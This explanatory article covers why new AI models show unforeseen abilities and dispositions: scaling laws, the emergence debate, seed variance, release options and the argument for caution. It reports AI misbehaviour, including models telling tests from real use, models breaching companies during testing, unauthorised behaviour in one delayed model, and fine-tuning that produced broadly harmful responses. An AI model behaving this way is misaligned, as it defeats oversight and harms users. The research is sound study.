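# Unforeseen properties of newly trained AI models and the case for caution before release

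## What can be unforeseen in a new model, and the argument for waiting

An unforeseen property of an AI model is an ability or tendency that its developer had not predicted, or had not found, by a given point, such as the start of training or the day of release. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have surprised their developers often enough that some people want developers to withhold each new model from the public until someone has examined it, much as drug law requires companies to test new medicines before selling them. Some companies now act on a version of this idea. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve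 safety*.

### How developers make a model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple mathematical operations on numbers that stand for words. Its response to a prompt depends on its parameters, or weights: the numbers, sometimes trillions of them, that set the strength of the connections inside the network. Nobody knows how to choose good values in advance. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, researchers therefore start with random values and give the network a huge body of text and one task, to predict the next word. After each attempt an algorithm nudges the parameters in whatever direction makes the correct word slightly more likely. In symbols, if $w_t$ is the word at position $t$ in a text of $T$ words and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, training pushes down the quantity

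$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

which is large when the model gives low probability to the words that actually come next. The formula has no term for translating, writing software or flattering a user. If some grasp of chemistry helps to predict text about chemistry, the nudges tend to produce it, and no engineer has to ask for it.

This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey guided by more than 100 experts. Post-training comes next. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's outputs and adjust its parameters to favour outputs that score well. The scores may come from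 human raters or, for mathematics and code, from automatic checks of the answer. Developers alternate these techniques with tests until the model meets their specifications, then build it into a product with filters, a chat window and tools such as web search.

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* describes AI models as "grown, not built". Engineers choose the data, the size of the network and the scoring, and training produces the model's behaviour. They can read every parameter in the finished model and record the activity of every component as it answers, but Quanta Magazine points out that these numbers are little help in predicting its response to a new prompt. A model may use different procedures for slight variations of the same task, and when researchers switch off one part, other parts sometimes take over its function. Developers learn what their model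 can do largely by testing it, as an outsider would.

Overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computing power, parameters and data, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges. Particular abilities are harder to predict, because some appear to improve suddenly between a smaller model and a larger one, though researchers dispute how real these jumps are.

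### Capabilities and dispositions

A capability is what a model can do when someone prompts and equips it well. A disposition is what it tends to do, such as deceive, flatter or exceed its instructions. In *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, Shevlane (2023) bases a testing scheme for Google DeepMind on much the same distinction, arguing that developers should measure whether a model has dangerous capabilities and, separately, how prone it is to apply them harmfully.

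The distinction between a model's capabilities and its tendencies matters because they contribute to harm in different ways. A criminal who wants malware already intends harm, so he needs only a capable model that will comply. An accident with a well-meaning user requires a fault in the model's own tendencies. As a cautious rule of thumb, Shevlane proposes that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it was misused or had bad tendencies.

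Testing also works differently for capabilities and dispositions. One success proves that a model has a capability, but a failure is inconclusive because a better prompt or an extra tool might have brought success. Test results therefore give only a lower bound on what the model can do. A disposition is more like how often a model behaves a certain way across situations, so measuring it depends on which situations the tester thought of. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so good behavior in a test may not carry over.

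OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 at least partly because of how the model tended to behave. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that gain against unauthorised behaviour.

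### Three moments at which a property can escape notice

People who argue about surprises in AI often have different moments in mind.

If a developer fails to predict a property before training, nobody will have prepared safeguards for it. Testers may still find the property on their first day with the finished model, before the public has used it.

Testers can also miss a property that is already present at release. Anderljung and colleagues recount that years after OpenAI first deployed GPT-3, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made the model malfunction in a way that nobody had documented. The malfunction was harmless. In general, tests can show that a behaviour is present much more easily than they can show that it is absent. The Centre for Future Generations observes that if a model does not lie in a hundred tests, the testers know for sure only that it did not lie in those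 hundred.

Tests before release can miss rare behaviour that appears once the public uses a model. Suppose that a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, and that the tests are a fair sample of ordinary use. A hundred tests will miss the behaviour with probability $0.9999^{100}$, or about 99%. Testers need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A million prompts from the public will produce about a hundred cases. Anderljung and colleagues quote Amodei making the same point, that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do.

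A property can also arise after release. Anderljung and colleagues list several ways in which people have drawn new abilities from existing models: telling the model to reason step by step, connecting it to a calculator or search engine, using another model to search for better prompts, building it into a larger program, and fine-tuning it on new data. Fine-tuning is the clearest case because it changes the model's parameters. A better prompt leaves them unchanged, so the ability was arguably there all along and the testers missed it. A workable, if blurry, way to separate missed abilities from new ones is to ask whether testers could have found them with the methods known at the time. If not, longer testing with those methods would not have helped, and safety depends on what the developer can still do after release.

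### Forms of release

Release means making a model available outside the developer, which can be done to different degrees. The table follows the spectrum that Bengio and colleagues describe, which starts with models a developer keeps entirely to itself.

| Form | What outsiders can do | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing directly | All use of the model |
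| Hosted access (Midjourney v7) | Use the model through one app or website | Access, for everyone at once |
| Programming interface (Claude 4) | Send requests from their own software | Access, for everyone at once |
| Interface with fine-tuning (GPT-5) | Also adapt the model to their needs | Access, including to the adapted versions |
| Open weights (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | Download, run, modify and copy the model | Nothing reliably |
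| Open weights with data and code (BLOOM) | Also study and reuse the training process | Nothing reliably |

Anthropic showed in June 2026 how quickly a company can reverse hosted access. It launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then withdrew both under a US government export-control directive. By 16 June, Pygas (2026) was explaining the ban to puzzled users in *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*). No developer could withdraw open weights this way. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the model keeps it.

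The rows of the table are less separate than they look. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Closing an interface also doesn't take back the outputs that users have already collected. In March 2023 Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA on sample outputs from one of OpenAI's hosted models to imitate ChatGPT, for less than $600. Anderljung and colleagues give both cases as examples of how fast abilities spread.

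Internal use carries risks too, since a model can act on the outside world before release. Models have breached other companies during testing, as Scripps News notes, and Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated keeping their strongest models in-house, according to an Axios story cited in unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that internal use does not guarantee safety either.

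Staged release is a middle option between withholding a model and giving it to everyone. The developer gives a few users access first and widens access as evidence comes in. This suits hosted models best, because the developer can still withdraw access after each step.

### The precautionary principle

The case for waiting draws on the precautionary principle, an idea from environmental policy with versions of very different strength. In Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify putting off cost-effective steps to protect the environment. This is a weak form of the principle because it rules out only one reason for inaction and still requires the steps to be worth their cost. Some critics find it true but trivial,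 since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking care.

Anthropic's recent conduct fits the weak form fairly well. Amodei described a six-week delay to the next model's early training as proactive, not a response to a particular danger. He also said he might extend it if the company was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

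The strong form of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof from the public to the proponent of an activity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* records that about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists called for this at the 1998 Wingspread conference. An article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, traces the strong form to the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature, which says activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. Applied to AI, the strong form means a developer should not release a model until it has shown that the model is safe. No finite set of tests could meet that standard if it is taken literally, as the example of the hundred tests for lying illustrates.

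The standard objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle is that it ignores the harm done by waiting. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls it "paralyzing" because every option, including inaction, carries some risk, so a rule against unproven risks forbids all of them. An unreleased model cannot help a doctor make a diagnosis or help a software company fix a flaw before attackers find it.

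In decision theory, a precise version of the dispute is over when to follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. A chooser following maximin takes the first, because 6 is more than 5. But if the better outcome has a 99% probability in each case, the expected values are 6.99 and 14.90, and choosing the first option looks absurd. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to cases that meet four conditions: the probabilities are unknown or very insecure, the chooser cares relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. Someone who thinks a new model could bring large medical or scientific benefits will deny that the second condition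 holds, even while conceding that nobody knows the odds of disaster.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for caution concludes that developers should not release a new model to the public until they or others have examined it. It has five premises and does not need the strong principle.

1. New models have unforeseen properties. Theory, controlled training experiments and the record of predictions made before training bear on this.
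2. Some of these properties could do serious harm. The evidence comes from tests of finished models and from incidents in use.
3. Examination before release would find enough of them. To check this, one has to compare what testers found before release with what came to light afterwards.
4. Harm after release is hard to undo. The relevant evidence is how fast copies and imitations spread, and how well developers have managed to repair or withdraw a model.
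5. Waiting costs less than it saves. Withheld releases offer a few cases, and the pre-market testing of chemicals and drugs offers a much longer record.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, and evidence for one can weaken another. If nobody can tell what a model can do by inspecting its parameters, the model is likely to surprise its developer, but examiners will also find it harder to discover those surprises in time. Anderljung and colleagues favour risk assessment before deployment, but they also say that developers have learned much of what they know about their models' limits by releasing them gradually to groups of users. If wide use reveals problems that examiners cannot find, waiting longer may delay the discovery of those problems as well as the harm they cause.

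## Theory: why abilities might appear without warning

Theorists disagree about whether a developer who can forecast a new model's average error can also forecast its abilities.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small models, for how the loss $L$ (the measure of bad next-word prediction that training pushes down) falls as developers spend more computing power $C$. In its simple form,

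$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $a$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants, and $L_\infty$ is the error that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. Similar laws relate loss to the number of parameters and the amount of data. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

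In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured a small exponent, about 0.083, for how loss falls with the number of parameters in Pythia, a family of open models. At that rate, a model with ten times as many parameters has a loss about 17% lower, since $10^{-0.083} \approx 0.83$. The measurement leaves out the largest of their seven models, which did not fit the curve.

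The loss is an average over every kind of text. If $f_i$ is the share of words that call on skill $i$, and $L_i$ is the loss on those words, then

$$L = \sum_i f_i L_i .$$

A scaling law forecasts a model's average loss, but not its loss on each kind of example. Suppose a piece of chemical knowledge matters for one word in 100,000. A model that cut its loss on those words from 5 bits to zero would lower its average loss by 0.00005 bits, too little to notice on the curve. Researchers who split the loss by groups of examples have found breakthroughs that the average hides, according to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026).

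### Emergent abilities as Wei and colleagues defined them

In 2022 Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a chart of score against training compute, the score stays at the level of guessing up to some point, then climbs well above it.

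"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) lists dozens of abilities that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. On a set of exam questions covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Some techniques also began to help only at a certain size. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters.

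GPT-3 did no better than chance, at any size up to 175 billion parameters, on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. That explanation was reasonable but wrong, because Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

The size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where two models more than twice its size performed close to chance. Wei and colleagues suspect that better data and differences in architecture explain the result. So a developer can get a new ability by improving the training data, without making its models larger.

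All of these models are now obsolete, but the definition still frames the dispute. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### The objection that scoring creates the jumps

The main challenge came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which makes a model's smooth improvement look sudden.

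A task that needs ten correct steps in a row succeeds with probability $p^{10}$ if each step succeeds independently with probability $p$.

| Success rate per step | Average number of correct steps | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

A researcher who counts correct steps sees steady progress down the middle column, while one who credits only finished tasks sees almost none until $p$ reaches about 0.8, and then a rapid rise. Small tests make the rise look even more sudden, because they miss rare successes just as they miss rare misbehaviour. At $p = 0.5$, a test with 100 questions will give a score of zero about nine times in ten.

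Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored answers as entirely right or wrong, ability seemed to appear suddenly in the largest model. When they scored the same answers by how many digits needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with model size. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models got answers entirely right more often than chance.

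They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that had supplied many of the claimed examples. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules: whether the output matches the correct text exactly, and whether the model gives its highest probability to the correct option. Finally, they tried to produce apparent emergence where nobody had reported it. They took small image networks whose error fell smoothly as the networks got larger, and counted only the images that a network reconstructed to within a chosen error. Measured this way, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

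Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage exists only because of the "choice of metric". The paper argues more narrowly that some previously claimed abilities appear to be mirages. It explicitly does not say that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Evidence that some jumps survive better scoring

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes a direct test of the objection. The researchers tracked models' performance on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions during training. They replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability that the model gave to the correct option and with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options. Both continuous measures stayed flat until the model's pre-training loss fell below a certain value,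 and then improved. The researchers therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size, so that an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

This finding only partly helps forecasters. They can use a scaling law to estimate when a model will reach a given loss, but the researchers found the threshold by watching models pass it. Nobody knows the threshold for an ability that no model has yet shown.

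*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also disputes the mirage account and lists tasks where the jumps remain, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation. It questions the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify jumps, which divides the total improvement by the typical change between neighbouring models. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence, though most people would call the step from 20% to 90% a jump.

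For some tasks, the structure of the network also sets a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) presents a retrieval problem that a network can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. Changing the scoring rule does not remove that threshold. It is unclear how many real tasks resemble this one, and a model that writes out intermediate steps may get around some limits on depth.

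### Why a smooth curve can still bring sudden harm

Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, all-or-nothing scoring may be appropriate for safety. Someone who completes nine of the ten steps needed to break into a network has not broken in. When the success rate per step rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the average number of correct steps rises by less than one, but the chance of a completed attack rises from 35% to 90%, so the jump in the chart is also a jump in danger. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this when they say that the best metric depends on what people care about.

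At $p = 0.5$, a single attempt almost always fails, but someone who can freely make 1,000 independent attempts has about a 62% chance of succeeding at least once.

The mirage argument is useful because it implies that we can forecast a jump of this kind by measuring the steps. For example, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If each answer consists of $m$ equally hard steps with loss $\ell$ per step, accuracy is $e^{-m\ell}$, and its negative logarithm is proportional to $\ell$. That logarithm is 4.61 and 2.53 for the two smaller models, so the loss per step fell roughly as the number of parameters to the power $-0.78$. Extending this trend to 175 billion parameters gives an accuracy of about 72%, not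 far from the actual 80%.

This calculation was made in hindsight from two rounded numbers, and the rounding alone could put the forecast anywhere between 60% and 83%. Still, a developer could have used it to anticipate that the ability to add was coming. The scaling law for average loss would not have helped, because with the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured, the same calculation predicts an accuracy of about 13%. Arithmetic improved far faster than language prediction as a whole, and only measurements of arithmetic could reveal that. Developers have since tried real forecasts of this kind, with mixed accuracy.

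### Abilities as discrete units

Michaud and colleagues propose that sudden abilities and the smooth decline in average loss have the same cause. They suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Models learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and larger models learn more of them.

The smooth curve follows if usefulness declines in a particular way. Let the $k$-th quantum matter for a share $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ of the text, and let the model's loss on a word be $b$ if it lacks the relevant quantum and $a$ if it has it. A model that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has average loss

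$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \text{constant}\times n^{-\alpha}.$$

If every quantum takes the same number of parameters, the number learned, $n$, grows in proportion to model size, which gives a scaling law in parameters. Each skill appears abruptly, but there are so many that the average looks smooth.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem to test whether this can happen. It contained 500 subtasks, some common and some rare. In each, a network had to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a string was odd or even. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly from most to least common, while their average loss fell along a power law.

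The theory fits real language less neatly. In the Pythia models, the loss on some words dropped sharply at one model size, but on most words it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues can explain this by supposing that most words depend on several quanta. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and that some sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run at each size. They also grouped words by which parameters the smallest model relied on to predict them, and found that the sizes of the groups declined roughly as the theory requires. This is weak support for the theory, because the measured slope was $-1.24$ against a predicted $-1.08$, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

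Other work questions the order in which models learn skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quanta model predicts how loss falls with parameters but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. A rival "domino" model, in which a model starts learning one skill when it finishes another, seems to match published results on training steps better, though it also fits some results poorly.

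If the account is roughly right, a developer could forecast an ability from how often the training text requires it. With an exponent of 0.083, a skill that is ten times rarer should require a model about eight times larger. But nobody has a list of the quanta, and it's hard to estimate how often ordinary text requires a skill such as finding a flaw in unfamiliar software.

Warning signs may appear inside the network before test scores improve. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that models gradually built up internal features that did little to improve their answers, then suddenly mastered the whole task. Someone who knew which features to look for could have predicted the ability while the test score was still flat.

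### Underspecification and dispositions

The theories so far are about capabilities. Dispositions can surprise developers for a different reason, which researchers call underspecification. Many models fit the training data equally well but behave differently outside it.

A small example shows the problem. Suppose that developers train an assistant on conversations in which the user always happens to be right. Let $t$ be 1 if a reply is true and 0 if not, and let $g$ be 1 if the reply agrees with the user and 0 if not. The developers' ratings reward good replies, and a model learns to score replies by

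$$s = w_1 t + w_2 g .$$

In the training data $t$ and $g$ are always equal, so every choice with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fits the ratings perfectly. One such model puts all its weight on truth ($w_1 = 1$) and another puts it all on agreement ($w_2 = 1$). They have the same loss and will get the same score on any test made up of similar conversations. Their behavior starts to differ when a user makes a mistake, which the first model corrects and the second endorses.

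More computing power doesn't settle which of these models the developers get, because both already fit the data perfectly. The result depends on other influences on training, such as the random starting values of the parameters, whose effects researchers have studied by repeating training with different values. More varied data does help, since even a few conversations with mistaken users would distinguish telling the truth from agreeing with the user. But the developers have to think of including those conversations, and they have to think of similar examples for every other pair of tendencies that coincide in the data.

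Capabilities are less exposed to this problem when training rewards them directly. A model that cannot add will have a high loss on text full of sums. But two models that add correctly may have the same loss even if one flatters its users and the other is frank. *Mind your Language (Model)* (Luccioni and Rogers, 2023) describes a related fault on ordinary tasks, "shortcut learning", in which early language models picked up accidental correlations in their training data and became unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

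### The complex-systems critique

Some scientists who study emergence in physics and biology think AI researchers misuse the word. Krakauer and colleagues reserve it for cases where a system reorganises so that a simpler description can predict its behaviour. In fluid dynamics, their standard example, an engineer can predict the flow of water from its pressure and density without tracking any molecules. This definition doesn't require a sudden change. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, takes novelty as the defining feature, and writes that nobody has established whether unpredictability or discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for it.

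Krakauer and colleagues sort the claims about language models into three kinds:

- Particular abilities improve sharply as developers scale up the model or its data.
- Models have abilities that nobody specifically trained them to have.
- Models trained only to predict the next item in a sequence form an internal "world model" of whatever the sequence describes.

The claims about sharp improvement and untrained abilities both assume that the ability is new and general, does not come from memorised examples, is absent from simpler models, and is unexpected given the data and the model's size. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that nobody has conclusively verified any of these assumptions. They find the evidence for world models more provocative but still incomplete. Their main example is a network trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, which seemed to form a representation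 of the board. Another study found that this representation might be a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network used it to choose moves was weak.

The critique weakens claims about intelligence more than it weakens the case for caution. A model that can give instructions for making a poison because it memorised an obscure document has no emergent ability in the physicist's sense, but its developer may be just as surprised, and the instructions will work just as well. The assumption that abilities are unexpected does matter to the case for caution, and outsiders can't easily check it. Luccioni and Rogers point out that showing an ability was not learned from the data requires knowing what was in the data, which companies often keep secret.

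### What theory can and cannot establish

Theory can show that a model can gain an unforeseen ability even when its loss was forecast perfectly. One clear example is enough to show this, and the artificial problem with 500 subtasks is such an example. The assistant whose users are always correct shows that a model can also gain an unforeseen disposition in this way.

Researchers cannot prove that an ability was unpredictable in principle, because they would have to show that no measurement on smaller models could have given a warning. They can only report that the measurements they tried gave none. Schaeffer and colleagues found a smoother score for arithmetic, which showed that it had been judged unpredictable too early. But they found that score after the fact, for a task everyone already knew about. A developer who wants to forecast a dangerous ability has to name it and break it into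 measurable steps before any model can do it.

These theories don't predict how often abilities will appear without warning. Smooth progress on each step, discrete skills and minimum network depth can all produce similar charts, but these explanations differ on how much warning a developer should expect. None of them implies that new abilities will tend to be harmful, or that tests on the finished model will miss a harmful one.

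## Controlled experiments on training and its side effects

To study how training produces unintended properties, researchers train models themselves and change one thing at a time. In experiments on abilities, they have mostly changed the random numbers that training starts from, and in experiments on dispositions, they have changed the training data.

### The same recipe with different random numbers

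A number called the seed determines the random starting values of a model's parameters and the order of its training text. Models that differ only in their seeds usually end up with similar average losses, but *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that some may learn a task that others fail completely.

Their main experiment tested addition in small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. At each size, they trained networks from 200 random seeds on sums of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters because some networks succeeded on the longer sums and others failed. As network size increased, the share that succeeded and the average score both rose fairly gradually, but the most common score jumped at a certain size. A researcher who trains one network per size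 will usually get something close to the most common score at each size, so the resulting chart will show a sudden jump.

Single-layer networks never solved the longer sums, even though they added perfectly at the lengths they were trained on. Successes appeared abruptly at three layers. The minimum size for success was therefore smaller than the size at which most networks succeeded. All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the clusters, because they remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted symbol in each answer.

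Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took two of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then trained each model further on different mixtures of news and multiple-choice exam questions, 80 times per mixture.

- With 5% exam questions, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format.
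- With 10%, the copies of the smaller model split. One cluster stayed near zero and the other reached at least 25%, the score for guessing among four options.
- With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around or above 25%.

The larger model did this consistently with only 10% exam questions. The average training loss showed no such split, so a developer watching it would have had no sign that some copies had failed. The experiment is modest, though. The clusters differed mainly in the format of their answers, and resetting part of a trained model only approximates training it from scratch.

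Zhao and colleagues also tested which of two rules a model learns when its training data fit both. They trained small networks to turn statements into questions. Every example of a question fit both the correct rule of English grammar and a cruder rule based on word order, while other sentences in the data gave indirect evidence for one rule or the other. When 90% of those sentences favoured the correct rule, three-layer networks scored around 70% on test sentences that distinguished the rules. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the cruder rule. The larger networks were therefore more consistent individually but differed more from one another. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, so the training data did not determine which rule a network would learn, the same problem as with the assistant whose users are always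 right.

### What changes inside the model when an ability appears

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the mechanism in the Pythia models. A transformer contains many attention heads, components that determine how much each earlier word counts towards the next prediction. An attention pattern is sparse if it draws on only a few of those words. For example, to complete a sequence of numbers that appeared earlier in the text, a model has to find where the latest number occurred before and copy the number after it.

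The researchers studied five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. The training runs had saved copies of the models along the way, so the researchers could find when each model first got an answer right. On the task of repeating a sequence, all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million succeeded, while some smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned earlier on average, though the timing varied a good deal with the seed. The probability a model assigned to the correct answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

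At the same moment, some attention heads stopped spreading their attention almost evenly and began focusing on the relevant words. To test whether this caused the improvement, the researchers transplanted attention patterns from the copy just after the jump into the copy just before it. Transplanting the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the ability. The earlier copy could evidently do the rest of the task and lacked only the attention to the relevant words.

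The researchers then built artificial tasks in which they knew the right pattern. In one, each output bit depended on a few bits of an input string. With 16-bit strings and three relevant bits per output, a network learned the outputs abruptly, one after another. With 32-bit strings, networks learned almost nothing in 10,000 training steps unless the pattern was extremely simple. When the researchers pushed the network's attention towards the right bits, the long plateau disappeared. If language works the same way, models should tend to learn late and suddenly when an ability requires finding a few relevant facts in a long document. Nobody has shown this for advanced abilities. All the Pythia models in the study have fewer than a billion parameters, the tasks are elementary, and in the main analysis the researchers judged each task by a single example.

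Some sudden changes during training happen at such a regular point that a developer could plan for them. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 study of 34 transformers by Olsson and colleagues. All the models with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier text after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training.

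There is also evidence that seeds matter little for overall performance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs, ten at each of the same five sizes of Pythia. Accuracy on standard tests was generally consistent across seeds, with only two outliers, both of which had spikes in their loss during training. Yet models of the same size with similar scores often answered the same questions differently. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models with similar overall scores can therefore differ considerably in which questions they get right. In these runs, the seed changed both the starting parameters and the order of the text. Baherwani and colleagues, who appear to have used the same runs, attribute the differences to the starting parameters, but the design can't separate the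 two effects.

### Why a forecast may have to be a probability

Let $q(N)$ be the share of seeds with which a model of size $N$ learns a task. Let $s(N)$ be the average score of the models that learn it and $f(N)$ that of the models that do not. The average over all seeds is

$$\bar{x}(N) = q(N)\,s(N) + \bigl(1-q(N)\bigr)\,f(N).$$

This average can rise smoothly even if hardly any model scores near it. A developer who trains one large model will get a result near $s$ or $f$, so a useful forecast has to include $q$, the chance that the model learns the task.

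If 10% of seeds succeed at one model size, 20% at the next and 40% at the third, a developer who trains one model at each size has a $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.6$ chance, or 43%, of seeing three failures. If a fourth, larger model then succeeds, the ability will seem to have appeared suddenly. With ten models at each size, the chance of missing every success falls to about 0.02%, and the rising share of successes gives the developer early warning of the ability.

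Ten runs are still a small sample. Even if all ten succeed, as they did for the larger Pythia models, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, because a rate that high would still produce ten successes about one time in twenty.

It is unclear whether chance variation between training runs matters for the largest models, because no one has repeated their training often enough to find out. In the small experiments, larger models usually succeeded more reliably. If that continues, chance should matter most for abilities only just within a model's reach, which developers most want to forecast, and least for abilities that smaller models already have. The researchers also knew in advance which abilities to look for, as in the hindsight forecast of arithmetic.

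### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model to change its behaviour in one area can also change its behaviour in others, though developers usually expect the rest to stay roughly the same. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts how they took models already trained to behave well and fine-tuned them on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful responses to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Researchers call it emergent misalignment, where "emergent" refers to broad misbehaviour arising from narrow training, not to the size of the model.

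In the control experiments, models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. Models fine-tuned on insecure code that the training data presented as educational did not change in this way either, so the flaws alone can't be the cause. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant, since giving flawed code to a student who asks for it is helpful, but giving it to a user without disclosing the flaws is not.

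That fits one leading explanation, described in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026). During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Training it to give harmful answers in one area may strengthen a malicious character that then shows up everywhere. In terms of underspecification, "write insecure code" and "be the sort of assistant who harms people" both fit the new data, and the model may learn the broader of the two. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* focuses instead on narrow fine-tuning eroding earlier safety training. An explanation based on erosion must also account for why educational examples of insecure code did not have the same effect.

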